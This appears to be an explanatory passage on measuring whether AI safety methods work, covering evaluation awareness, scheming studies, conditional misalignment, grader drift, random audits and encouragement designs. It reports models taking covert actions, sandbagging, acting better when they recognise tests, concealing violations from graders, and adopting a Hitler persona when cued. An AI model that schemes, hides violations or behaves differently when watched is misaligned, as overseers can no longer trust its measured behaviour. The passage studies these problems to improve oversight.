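An oversight method can also change the test. An automated review step, for example, is a kind of scaffold, meaning software around a model that divides up its tasks, gives it tools or passes its answers to another model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four sets of tests covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

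In one scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised each answer, and the first copy could then revise it, much like the review step in the invented company. This scaffold lowered the pooled share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as negligible. A scaffold that let the model reason in steps and use simple tools had the same small effect. The third scaffold, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, used separate calls to the model to answer them, and combined the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

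Map-reduce often changed the questions themselves, so the results don't establish that it makes models less safe. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them usually removed the answer options. The separate calls answered what looked like an open question, and the final call had to turn their replies into a choice. In a further experiment with matched questions, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7 per cent of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3 per cent in open form. The multiple-choice answers were scored with an answer key and the open answers by a language model, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone.

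The results also depended on the scoring rule. Gringras had a language model decide whether an answer was a refusal, and a keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which is a weakness because the study also tested that model. However, map-reduce still lowered the pooled score by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus 4.6 out.

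### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change the results even when the questions and the grader stay the same. Let p be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Then

measured rate = p × (rate when aware) + (1 − p) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it recognises a test and in 13 per cent when it does not. If it recognises the test in 20 per cent of runs, the measured rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 13 = 10.6 per cent. If a training step raises recognition to 60 per cent, the measured rate falls to 5.8 per cent, even though the model is as likely as before to misbehave when it recognises a test and when it does not. Real users would see no improvement, because their requests seldom look like tests and the rate for them stays near 13 per cent.

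### Training a model not to scheme

The best-known example of this difficulty is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. They tried to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against deception and collected examples in which the models cited the rules and obeyed them. They then fine-tuned the models on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, and finished with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the models' actions.

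The training covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking a rule to complete a task, while the 26 evaluations, with over 180 environments, tested for many more, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The share of runs with such a remark rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini. Hobbhahn (2025) explained in a talk about the study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, that a remark counted only if the model wrote that somebody was testing its alignment or honesty. A remark about being in a simulation did not count.

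This increase can explain very little of the improvement. Even if o3 never acted covertly in runs where it mentioned a test, the rise in such runs from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent would lower the measured rate of covert action only from 13.0 to about 12.7 per cent. For awareness to explain the whole fall to 0.4 per cent, o3 would have to recognise the test in about 97 per cent of runs and never act covertly when it did. The strict count cannot rule this out, because it misses any recognition that o3 does not write down.

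To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Comparing aware and unaware runs would not have been enough, because a crude test may be easy to recognise and offer little temptation. According to Hobbhahn, they removed mentions of a test from the reasoning and had the model continue until they had versions that never mentioned one. Covert actions rose from 13 to 24 per cent. When they inserted such mentions into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24 to 18 per cent.

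These results suggest that awareness reduces covert actions by between a quarter and a half. If the same held across all 26 evaluations, going from no awareness to complete awareness would only lower o3's rate from 13.0 to about 7, so most of the fall to 0.4 would need another explanation. However, the experiment changed only the written reasoning. Deleting a model's remark that it is being tested may not stop it from recognising the test from the prompt, in which case the true effect of awareness is larger. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* attributes part of the reduction to awareness, and Hobbhahn thought it very unlikely that awareness explained all of it. The arithmetic supports both judgements but does not determine the exact share.

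The improvement was smaller in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent, a fall of 55 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for o3 in the main tests. OpenAI warned that it had measured the two differently and named awareness of being tested as only one possible reason for the gap. Training against secret rule-breaking may also transfer poorly to everyday deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a piece of work.

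Awareness can also rise without any safety training. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, the share of test runs with an explicit mention rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. At the earlier example's rates of 1 and 13 per cent, this rise would lower measured misbehaviour from about 12.8 to 10.5 per cent. A company that compared an old model with a newer one could easily credit this drop to whatever safety method it had introduced in between.

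### Awareness that models do not mention

Counting how often models mention being tested is becoming a less useful way to measure whether they recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures on Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share of runs in which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Anyone who tracked only these unprompted mentions would have thought that awareness had dropped by four-fifths. Asking afterwards has a weakness too, because a model may work out that it was being tested only when asked.

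Researchers hope to use a model's internal activity to detect when it recognises a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tested this by training an open model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep that recognition out of its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods to the model's activity before the sign appeared, but none reliably predicted which answers would contain it. The trained model reacted mainly to exam-style questions. On several standard safety tests, it printed the sign in at most 5 per cent of its answers unless the prompt announced an evaluation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subtler recognition, though that is presumably harder to detect.

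The effect of awareness of being evaluated on behaviour also varies. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and this greatly reduced the measured bias. But Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment on open models in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on its own model and can't use a correction factor from another.

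### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

A training step can also confine misbehaviour to situations that the test leaves out. If developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, it may start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent it: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected.

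On standard questions, all three could reduce misaligned answers to almost nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time with up to 90 per cent insecure code in the training mixture. But when a prompt asked for the answer as Python code, a cue that resembled the training data, the rate was 22.3 per cent even with only 20 per cent insecure code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards worked much better, reducing the rate with the cue to 0.41 per cent, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

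The cues were sometimes hard to foresee. One set of training examples led models to give Hitler's name as their own in 31 per cent of replies. Inoculation prompting reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten models. The behaviour returned in nearly all replies when the prompt included the inoculating instruction. In some models it returned even when the prompt gave the opposite instruction and told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

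Dubiński and colleagues used small-scale fine-tuning, which they call a toy setting, and the interventions reduced misbehaviour overall. But standard questions show how a model behaves without the cue, and a method can greatly improve that behaviour while changing behaviour with the cue much less. If the invented company's tests contain no cues but a tenth of its real work does, the tests will overstate the benefit.

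### One frozen grader for old and new outputs

The first precaution against detection bias is to score all outputs with the same grader, keeping its version and instructions fixed. The company can take stored runs with and without the method, remove dates and other signs of which runs used it, and give them to the grader in random order. This removes the bias if the share detected rose from 50 to 80 per cent only because the monitoring improved.

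A grader can be inconsistent even when nobody changes it. To check for drift, Gringras had the same language model score 10,870 answers again, and it gave the same label to 98.3 per cent of them. This is good agreement, but the label still changed for 17 answers per 1,000. If most of those changes went in one direction, they could be larger than an effect of 6 per 1,000.

More seriously, a frozen grader can still become less accurate when the outputs change. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of open violations and 30 per cent of concealed ones. Before a training step, the model commits 40 violations per 1,000 runs, 30 open and 10 concealed, so the grader finds 24 + 3 = 27. If the step leads the model to commit 10 openly and conceal 30, the grader finds 8 + 9 = 17. Violations appear to fall by 10 per 1,000 runs, but the true number is still 40. Graders that read a model's reasoning are especially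 vulnerable to this, since later training may make the reasoning shorter or less candid.

### Random audits

To find out how much the monitor misses, the company needs a sample that does not depend on the monitor. It can choose runs at random from both groups and have auditors examine them without knowing which group a run came from or whether the monitor flagged it. If the auditors are accurate, the share of runs in which they find a violation estimates V directly, and comparing their findings with the monitor's alarms gives d.

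Because violations are rare, auditors would have to read about 15,500 runs from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 34 violations per 1,000 runs at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would have to read more if runs from the same team resemble each other. Reading is also slow. Hobbhahn recalled that, for the anti-scheming study, about six people spent several full days reading the reasoning behind suspected covert actions.

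The company can save effort by auditing every flagged run and only a random sample of the rest. Suppose 10,000 runs with the method contain 340 violations, of which the monitor flags 272 and misses 68, with no false alarms. If auditors read the 272 flagged runs and 1,000 of the other 9,728, they can expect to find about 7 missed violations. They multiply the number they find by 9.7 to estimate the total missed. The standard error of the estimated violation rate is about 2.5 per 1,000 runs, compared with about 5 if they read 1,272 runs chosen at random from all 10,000. With either approach, auditors will miss violations that leave no trace in the logs or that they fail to understand.

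### Realistic tests and production data

The obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is a test that looks like real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader with fixed instructions estimated how often the new model misbehaved. After the release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

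A detector built on GPT-5.2, asked to tell tests from real use, labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. For simulated conversations, this and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84 per cent of cases. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 92 per cent of cases and the difficult prompts in 54 per cent.

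The forecasts of actual rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, the model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and were assessing their own method, traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They also note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

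Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find out what lets a model recognise such a test. The institute took coding tasks that its staff had given to Claude and ran them in the test environment. If a model recognises these as tests, the cause is the environment, since the tasks are real.

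Measured misconduct can fall when a test is made more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. An artificial test can therefore exaggerate misconduct by provoking it, as well as hide it by alerting the model that it is being tested. The cited result combines two changes, so it can't be used to determine how much each contributed.

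Developers can at least compare how often models mention tests during evaluations and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did this for a new model and found similar rates, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. It also warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

### Tests under varied cues

An evaluator that cannot hide a test from the model can vary the cues that suggest a test and see whether the method's effect changes. The company would run its tasks with a note calling them an evaluation, with a note calling them real work, and with no note, for models with and without the training step. If the step helps only when the note mentions an evaluation, the improvement is unlikely to carry over to users. *Propensity Inference* (2026) similarly varies many features of a test, such as whether anybody oversees the model's actions, and estimates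 how each changes the odds that a model will mention being tested.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can create a new bias. Suppose half the tests are crude, with a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent, and half are subtle, with a rate of 21 per cent. The average is 13 per cent. If a training step leads the model to recognise and mention all the crude tests but doesn't change its behaviour, the analyst will discard those runs and the measured rate will rise from 13 to 21 per cent. Cues that the evaluator assigns avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the model notices.

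A model may not believe a note describing a test as real work. The evaluator also has to think of the right cues. Dubiński and colleagues argue that someone who does not know the bad training examples is unlikely to guess which cues bring the behaviour back. A developer can search its own training data for recurring formats, phrases and subjects and put them into its test prompts, but an outside evaluator usually has no access to that data.

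## Non-compliance and randomised encouragement

A company that counts violations accurately still has to find out which teams used the method. Non-compliance is any difference between a team's assignment (what the company told it to do or offered it) and its uptake (what it did). A team may not use a method it was assigned, or may use one it was not assigned. Non-compliance is common wherever people decide for themselves how to work.

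### How teams depart from their assignment

A team that is supposed to have its agents' actions reviewed may switch the reviews off in the week before a release because the agents spend too long waiting. Reviewers on another team may approve every request without reading it, and the logs will still show full uptake. A team outside the programme may copy the review script from colleagues. Many teams will use the method for only some runs.

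*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls non-compliance one-sided if some units assigned to the treatment don't receive it but no units in the control group do. One-sided non-compliance requires a way to keep the control group from getting the treatment. In a company whose teams share code, non-compliance in both groups is more likely.

Even in a large trial, participants may use the tool they are assigned only a minority of the time. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 238 physicians at UCLA that compared usual care with two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30 to 34 per cent of visits, and roughly 15 per cent of those who had one never used it. One of the scribes, Nabla, cut the time spent on notes by 9.5 per cent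 over all visits. If the whole saving came from the roughly one third of visits in which physicians used Nabla, the saving in those visits was about 30 per cent. A hospital that expects similar use should plan on the 9.5 per cent saving, but the 30 per cent estimate is more relevant to what the tool can do when physicians use it.

### Comparing users with non-users

When some teams do not comply with their assignment, comparing the teams that used the method with those that did not can give a biased estimate, because the two groups might have differed even without the method. Suppose that six careful teams in the invented company adopt it and the six others do not. Without the method, the careful teams would have 34 violations per 1,000 runs and the others 46. (These examples leave out the background trend because it affects all teams equally.) The method lowers the careful teams' rate to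 28, so the comparison gives 46 − 28 = 18, three times the true effect of 6. The other 12 are selection bias, the difference there would have been between the two groups without the method.

Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, traces this problem to how treatments are assigned. Statisticians developed their methods for experiments on plots of land, where researchers assigned fertiliser by chance. Economists study people and firms, who choose their treatment, often because they expect to gain from it. In an example Imbens takes from the economist A. D. Roy, everyone takes up either hunting or fishing, whichever they do better. Comparing the two groups' catches then reveals little about what an average person would gain by switching.

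Even with random assignment, comparing teams that used the method with teams that did not is unreliable if teams could choose whether to follow their assignment. Dropping the teams that did not follow it does not solve the problem, because this is likely to remove careless teams from the group assigned to the method and keen teams from the group assigned to go without it.

### The intention-to-treat effect

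An analyst can avoid this bias by comparing the groups exactly as chance formed them. Let Z be 1 for teams assigned to the method and 0 for the rest. The intention-to-treat effect is

E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0],

where the first average includes assigned teams that never used the method and the second includes unassigned teams that copied it.

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering teams the method, with whatever uptake results. It is useful to a manager deciding whether to offer the method to more teams in the same way, but it does not measure whether the reviews stop violations when teams carry them out. If a method prevents 6 violations per 1,000 runs, but half the assigned teams ignore it and no other team uses it, the intention-to-treat effect is a reduction of only 3 per 1,000. A manager who mistook this for the effect of the reviews might abandon a method that only needed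 better uptake.

Researchers often regard the intention-to-treat effect as cautious because non-compliance usually pulls it towards zero. This avoids overstating a safety method's benefits, but it also tends to understate its harms. If the reviews made engineers careless and raised the rate by 6, the estimated rise with the same partial uptake would be only 3, which is easier to overlook.

### Encouraging teams instead of withholding the method

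A company that refuses to withhold a method can still evaluate it with an encouragement design, which allows for non-compliance. Every team may use the method, and the company randomises only something that makes its use more likely. It might choose six teams by lot to get an engineer's help with installation, have the review step switched on by default, or receive a weekly reminder. The other six can adopt the method on the same day if they want to.

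*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, traces randomised encouragement designs to work by Zelen in 1979 and by Powers and Swinton in 1984. *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (2016) describes a well-known example from a general medicine clinic in Indiana between 1978 and 1980, where randomly chosen physicians received computer-generated letters encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Researchers could compare flu-related hospital visits between the patients of physicians who did and did not receive letters, without anyone being refused a vaccination. *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model* (2024) gives a commercial example, in which an online shop nudges randomly chosen customers to try an optional AI shopping assistant so that it can measure how the assistant affects purchases.

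The company can encourage whole teams to use the method and let each engineer decide. *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* (2020) describes this arrangement for villages, hospitals and medical practices. With only 12 teams, it would be sensible to pair teams with similar violation rates and toss a coin to choose which team in each pair to encourage. *The Essential Role of Pair Matching in Cluster-Randomized Experiments* (2009) describes an evaluation of Mexico's universal health insurance that combined matched pairs with encouragement in this way.

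An encouragement design largely avoids the ethical objection to a control group, because the company doesn't withhold the method from any team. But a company that has the resources to help all 12 teams is still withholding help that would have prevented violations.

### The complier effect

In the invented company, 5 of the 6 encouraged teams use the method, and so do 2 of the 6 others. The encouraged group's rate is 35 and the other group's is 38. Encouragement therefore lowered the rate by 3 and led 3 more of the 6 teams to use the method. If it lowered the rate only by increasing uptake, the whole fall came from those 3 teams, and because they are half the group, their average rate must have fallen by 6.

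The full derivation sorts teams by what they would do under each assignment. *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from EGAP, a network of social scientists, distinguishes four types. Always-takers use the treatment and never-takers refuse it, whatever their assignment. Compliers use it only if assigned to it, and defiers use it only if not assigned to it. The table shows an invented set of rates that would produce the company's results if each group of six has the same mix of types and contains no defiers.

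| Type of team | Teams in each group | Rate if not encouraged | Rate if encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Complier | 3 | 40 | 34 |
| Never-taker | 1 | 58 | 58 |
| Group average | 6 | 38 | 35 |

Encouragement makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers, because it doesn't change what they do. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore the share of compliers multiplied by the effect on them. That share equals the difference in uptake, so

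complier effect = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0])

= (35 − 38) / (5/6 − 2/6) = −3 / 0.5 = −6

where D is again 1 for teams that use the method. Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. The company can't observe the types, but the formula needs only the two average rates and the two levels of uptake.

With the same data, comparing the seven users with the five non-users would give a reduction of about 18. Dropping the three teams that did not follow their assignment and comparing the rest would give a reduction of about 14.

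Both figures include selection bias, which the ratio avoids because each group has the same mix of types, apart from chance.

### What the calculation assumes

Random encouragement is what economists call an instrument, a variable that shifts uptake and has no other connection with the outcome. *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993) sets out the conditions under which the ratio measures an effect of use. Each of these conditions can fail in a software company.

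Researchers have to assign the encouragement at random. If the engineer who helps with installation goes first to the teams that ask, the encouraged group will contain the keener teams, and the selection bias returns. Comparing teams whose managers already like the method with teams whose managers do not may also give a biased result, because managers who like the method may run more careful teams in general. Medical researchers make similar comparisons using physicians' preferences for one treatment over another, and *Bridging preference-based instrumental variable studies and cluster-randomized encouragement experiments* warns that such preferences may be linked to the outcome in ways other than through the treatment.

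The encouragement must affect violations only through use of the method. This condition, called the exclusion restriction, is the one a company is most likely to break by accident. Suppose the encouragement is an onboarding session that also teaches engineers to write clearer prompts, which lowers the violation rate by 2 in all six encouraged teams whether or not they adopt the reviews. The groups then differ by 5 instead of 3, and the formula gives 5 / 0.5 = 10 instead of 6. The error of 4 is twice the session's direct effect because the formula also divides that effect by the difference in uptake.

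Some researchers doubted the exclusion restriction in the flu study because even a letter can have a direct effect: a physician who has just read about flu may give other advice besides vaccination. The invented company could teach prompting to all 12 teams and randomise only something minor, such as a default setting. It could also look at teams whose tools cannot run the review step. If encouragement lowers violations there too, it must work through something other than the review step. Finding no such effect would support the exclusion restriction but wouldn't prove that it holds in the other teams.

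A less obvious breach occurs when encouragement makes existing users use the method more. Suppose that without encouragement the always-takers review only half of their runs, which halves the benefit, and with encouragement they review all of them. The groups then differ by 4, and dividing by 0.5 gives 8 instead of 6. The company can correct this by measuring uptake as the share of runs reviewed. Uptake then rises from 1/6 to 5/6, and dividing 4 by the increase of 4/6 gives 6. This works here because the benefit is proportional to the share of runs reviewed.

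The formula assumes that no team does the opposite of what it is encouraged to do. A team that would have adopted the method unprompted might refuse it once head office starts sending reminders. Imagine that each group of six contains one always-taker, four compliers and one such defier. Uptake is 5/6 with encouragement and 2/6 without, as before, so the company could not detect the defier from uptake. If the method lowers the compliers' rate by 6 and the defier's by 12, encouragement lowers the group average by (4 × 6 − 12) / 6 = 2. The formula then gives 4, which is less than the effect on either type. If the effect were 6 for both, the result would be correct despite the defier. A default setting that a team can reverse with one click is less likely to provoke defiance than weekly messages.

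Interference can distort the ratio, as it can any comparison between teams. For example, an encouraged team may pass its improved prompts to a team that was not encouraged.

Finally, the encouragement has to change uptake substantially. The company can check this directly in its logs, which it cannot do for the exclusion restriction. The standard error of the complier effect is roughly that of the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in uptake. With 1,000 runs from each of the 12 teams, the earlier standard error of nearly 16 for a difference between two groups of six becomes about 32, which is far too large to detect an effect of 6.

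The company could get a much more precise estimate by comparing each team with its own past. With 10,000 runs per team before the encouragement and 10,000 after it, and no other differences in how the teams' rates change, the standard error would be about 1.6 for the group difference and about 3.2 for the complier effect. But if only 3 of the 6 encouraged teams adopt the method, against 2 of the others, the difference in adoption rates, which is the divisor, falls to 1/6 and the standard error of the complier effect rises to nearly 10. The smaller divisor also increases the bias from the direct effect of the prompting lessons. If the groups differ by 1 because of the method and by 2 because of the lessons, the formula gives 18 instead of 6.

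### Whose effect it is

The complier effect applies to teams that change their behaviour when encouraged. A common objection is that nobody can identify these teams. An encouraged team that uses the method may be a complier or an always-taker, and the logs look the same either way. The company can estimate that half of its teams are compliers without knowing which ones they are.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If the company is considering offering the same help to its other teams, compliers are the teams whose behaviour would change. If it is considering requiring every team to use the method, it also needs to know the effect on never-takers, which the experiment does not measure. The team at 58 may have refused the reviews because its tasks are too specialised for any reviewer to judge, in which case forcing it to comply would achieve little, or it may be the team that would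 benefit most.

### Why compulsory and complete use defeats the design

If every team obeys a rule requiring the method, uptake is 100 per cent with or without encouragement. The formula divides by the difference in uptake, which is then zero. More data cannot help, because the encouragement doesn't change any team's behaviour. A training step built into a shared base model causes the same problem, because no team can decline it.

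Even where reviews are compulsory, if half the reviewers approve requests without reading them, the company can still randomise help that makes reading more likely, such as shorter queues or clearer summaries of what the agent wants to do. The log records an approval whether or not the reviewer read the request, so the company needs another measure of uptake. One option is to plant harmless requests that plainly break a rule and count how many the reviewers reject. However, clearer summaries may also help reviewers who were already reading the requests, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

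### Three experiments with a coding assistant

Companies have already run large trials with incomplete uptake among software developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three, run at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers or teams earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time (2022 and 2023) suggested code as a developer typed. The main outcome was again output rather than safety, measured by the pull requests a developer completed per week.

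At Microsoft, an email invited the chosen developers to sign up, but only 8.5 per cent did in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5 per cent. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to promote the tool, and uptake levelled off at just over 60 per cent within one to two months. The manufacturer invited everybody within about six weeks, in random order.

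Some developers in the control groups also used the tool. A few of Microsoft's control developers needed Copilot because they worked on related products. The company ended the experiment early, in April 2023, after others heard about AI coding tools and asked for access. By January 2024, 64.0 per cent of the control group had tried Copilot, compared with 75.6 per cent of the treated group.

Cui and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument for whether a developer had started using Copilot. At Microsoft and Accenture, they kept the control developers who had obtained access early, because removing them would have undone the randomisation. At the manufacturer, they dropped 24 people who had started before their invitation. This departs from an analysis by assignment, though dropping 24 people out of 3,054 can hardly have changed the result.

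The control groups' later access was a bigger problem. Once both groups have the tool, the difference in uptake shrinks, and each additional week adds more noise than information. Cui and colleagues therefore weighted each week by the difference in uptake between the two groups.

| Company | Developers analysed | Effect of assignment on pull requests (standard error) | Effect of use, weighted (standard error) |
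|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +3.9% (3.8) | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | 316 | +9.4% (9.7) | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Manufacturer | 3,030 | Not reported | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | 4,867 | +4.7% (3.6), first two companies only | +26.1% (10.3) |

The combined effect of use has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to 46 per cent, so even with nearly 5,000 developers the size of the gain is very uncertain. The result also depends on weighting by uptake. Without the weights, the combined estimate is 18.7 per cent with a standard error of 15.1, which is not statistically significant. The weighting is a reasonable way to gain precision, but nobody had registered it in advance, and if Copilot improved over time, it also changes which period's effect the estimate describes.

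The two effects in the table cover different periods, so dividing one by the other does not give the difference in uptake. Cui and colleagues' appendix reports both effects for the same period, Microsoft's first 29 weeks. Assignment raised output by an estimated 3.91 per cent (standard error 3.83), and use raised it by an estimated 22.19 per cent (standard error 22.02). The ratio implies an average difference in uptake of about 18 percentage points, which is low because most users signed up near the end of the period. Dividing the effect of assignment by this difference makes both the estimate and its standard error nearly six times larger, so it does not strengthen the weak evidence that Copilot had any effect.

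Cui and colleagues also estimated the gain using the timing of developers' own decisions to start using Copilot. This estimate was 7.6 per cent at Microsoft, lower than the weighted experimental estimate there, and 52.7 per cent at Accenture, much higher than the experimental estimate there. Chance could explain both gaps, and the two analyses may describe different developers. Still, a company with data only on voluntary users could not have told whether its estimate was too high or too low.

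The effect at each company applies to the developers who used Copilot because of that company's encouragement. Cui and colleagues suggest that people at Accenture may have used Copilot mainly to satisfy their managers, whereas those at Microsoft were freer to wait until they expected a benefit. The managers' involvement makes the exclusion restriction somewhat less plausible, because a manager who promotes a productivity tool might also press for more output.

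Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment in April 2023 after layoffs that affected 42 per cent of the participants. Microsoft, which kept the usage records, did not log the control group's uptake until October, so Cui and colleagues had to assume that nobody in that group had used Copilot before then. On that assumption, they estimated that using Copilot lowered the number of pull requests by 39 per cent, with a standard error of 37. Including this experiment reduces the combined estimate from 26.1 to 21.3 per cent. A company that wants to estimate the effect of use has to record uptake in both groups from the first day.

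### Checking compliance when people give up AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to avoid AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. They checked compliance with a browser extension and by asking participants about their use. The extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and inspected the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes those held on a phone or another computer. The researchers classified participants as non-compliant if either the extension or their own answers showed a violation.

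Among the 500 people who completed the final survey, 81.4 per cent of the treatment group and 91.6 per cent of the control group had complied fully. The true figures may be lower, because researchers could detect the use of another company's assistant on a phone only if the participant reported it, and members of the treatment group would receive an $80 bonus for complying. But a single message counted as non-compliance, so the other 18.6 per cent of the treatment group include people who abstained for nearly the whole fortnight.

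Zhao and colleagues based their main results on assignment and reported the complier analysis in a supplement. Assignment to two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group (p = 0.03). If the non-compliant participants gained nothing and nobody in the control group avoided AI for the full two weeks, the effect on compliers would be about 0.10 / 0.81 = 0.12. If the non-compliant participants gained nearly as much as the others, the effect on compliers would be close to 0.10. With compliance this high, the two analyses give similar results. All the compliance figures exclude the fifth of participants who never completed the final survey.

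## Attrition and selective participation

Some people left the ChatGPT experiment before its final survey. This is attrition, the loss of outcome data for units already assigned to a group. Other users presumably saw the invitation and stayed out because they did not want to give up AI for a fortnight. Refusals before random assignment change whom the result describes, while attrition afterwards can leave the two groups with different kinds of people, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

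### Loss before and after assignment

Suppose the invented company invites its 12 teams to a trial and the six hard-task teams decline. The company can still randomly assign the method among the six routine teams and compare them fairly, but the result only applies to routine teams. If the method lowers the violation rate by 2 on routine tasks and by 10 on hard ones, the estimated effect will be about 2. A manager who applied that estimate to the whole company would underestimate the average effect, which is 6, by two thirds.

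Now suppose that all 12 teams join, that the draw puts three routine and three hard-task teams in each group, and that the method lowers every team's rate by 6 violations per 1,000 runs. With complete data, the average rate is 34 in the group with the method and 40 in the group without it. If one hard-task team with the method stops sending in its logs, the average of the other five teams in its group is 28.4, although no agent's behavior has changed. The method then seems to prevent 11.6 violations per 1,000 runs, nearly twice the true number.

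Analysts often check for this by comparing the share of units lost from each group, but equal shares are weak evidence against it. If a routine team also drops out of the group without the method, that group's average rises to 45.6 and the apparent effect grows to 17.2, even though each group has lost one team in six.

Unequal attrition between randomised groups is a warning sign because, apart from chance, only the assignment can have caused it. It does not prove bias, however. If a server fault wiped a random fifth of the treated runs, the company's estimate would be less precise but not biased.

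*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) explains that equal loss rates protect a comparison when the assignment can affect in only one direction whether an outcome is missing, for example by causing losses but never preventing any. Equal rates then mean that the assignment did not change who stayed, so the same kinds of units remain on both sides. The invented company does not meet this condition, since one team left because it had the method and another because it did not.

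An analyst can partly test the condition by comparing the units that remain in each group on characteristics recorded before the draw, such as task difficulty. The test will miss any difference between the units that left the two groups if it doesn't show up in those characteristics.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has met both kinds of loss in its studies of programmers. The studies measured how long programmers took to finish tasks with and without AI. They did not measure how the models behaved, but they are relevant here because participants came to refuse the control condition, which was working without AI. A company could face the same refusal if it asked some of its teams to give up a method they had grown used to.

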